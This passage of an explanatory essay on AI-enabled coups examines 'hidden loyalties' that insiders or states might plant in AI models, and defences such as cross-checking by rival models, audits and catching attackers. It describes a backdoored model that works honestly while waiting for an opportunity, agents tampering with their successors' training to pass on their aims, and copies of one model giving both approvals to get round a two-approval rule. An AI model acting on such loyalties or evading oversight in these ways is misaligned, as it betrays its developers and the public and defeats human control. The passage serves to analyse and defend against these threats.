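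He names two ways the defence could fail. One attacker, most plausibly a state, might get into every leading company, or one company might pull so far ahead that no rival's model could check its work. He considers the second more likely than not. Cross-checking also works only on tasks where a disloyal answer looks different from a loyal one, so rival models would find nothing to flag in a model that does honest work for years while it waits for an opportunity.

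A further objection is that people who want power have easier ways to get it than risking prison by tampering with a model. A head of state who can openly demand obedient military AI may have no use for a hidden loyalty. The owner of a dominant AI company could spend its profits on lobbying, or, as Davidson and colleagues mention in a footnote, let the company grow until it legally controls most of a country's resources.

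This is a good reason to doubt that hidden loyalties account for most of the danger of AI-enabled coups, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because open methods work only while other people tolerate them. An army that would refuse to buy robots loyal to a company's chief executive might buy them if the loyalty were hidden. The objection applies least to foreign states, since no government would knowingly accept AI that served an adversary.

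Banerjee's 2026 essay also argues that catching an attacker once can do lasting good. A company can dismiss a disloyal researcher, help to prosecute him and retrain the model with more confidence. If the model became misaligned by accident, though, the next training run may produce another misaligned model for the same reasons. He admits that catching the attacker works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute and can send someone else. It may not work against a chief executive either, if the people who uncover the plot work for him.

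Banerjee suggests, more tentatively, that an attacker's own methods could help defenders detect hidden loyalties. Defenders who learn how an attacker inserts loyalties could insert one into a test model and study the traces it leaves. The attacker also needs a way to check that the insertion worked, and defenders might discover that check. Banerjee calls this possible but doesn't claim it is likely.

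### What developers have committed to

Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit training data and code as well as finished models, and to make their security robust against senior executives. They also want AI systems that do research to refuse requests to insert hidden loyalties. They cite three frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as examples of voluntary commitments to share information about what models can do. Some of these commitments cover models used only inside the company. This information could reveal that a company's leaders have much more powerful AI than everyone else, but not that someone had altered a model. Companies revise these frameworks, so the April 2025 versions may not show what each company now promises about tampering by its staff or executives.

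Banerjee wrote in a May 2026 essay that he was not confident that frontier companies had the monitoring, logging and security his defences require. This is an outsider's doubt, since he doesn't report inspecting any company.

### AI agents with staff access

AI agents that write a developer's code and prepare its data might tamper with its AI systems, just as employees with those jobs might. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned agent might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own aims. Such an agent doesn't need a grievance, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. The company can at most retrain it or shut it down.

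Agents could also let an insider get around a rule requiring two approvals for a change without a human accomplice. If two copies of the same model give the approvals, a flaw in that model may affect both, so an insider who has tampered with it could get both approvals. Having a human or a model from a different developer give the second approval would make it more independent.
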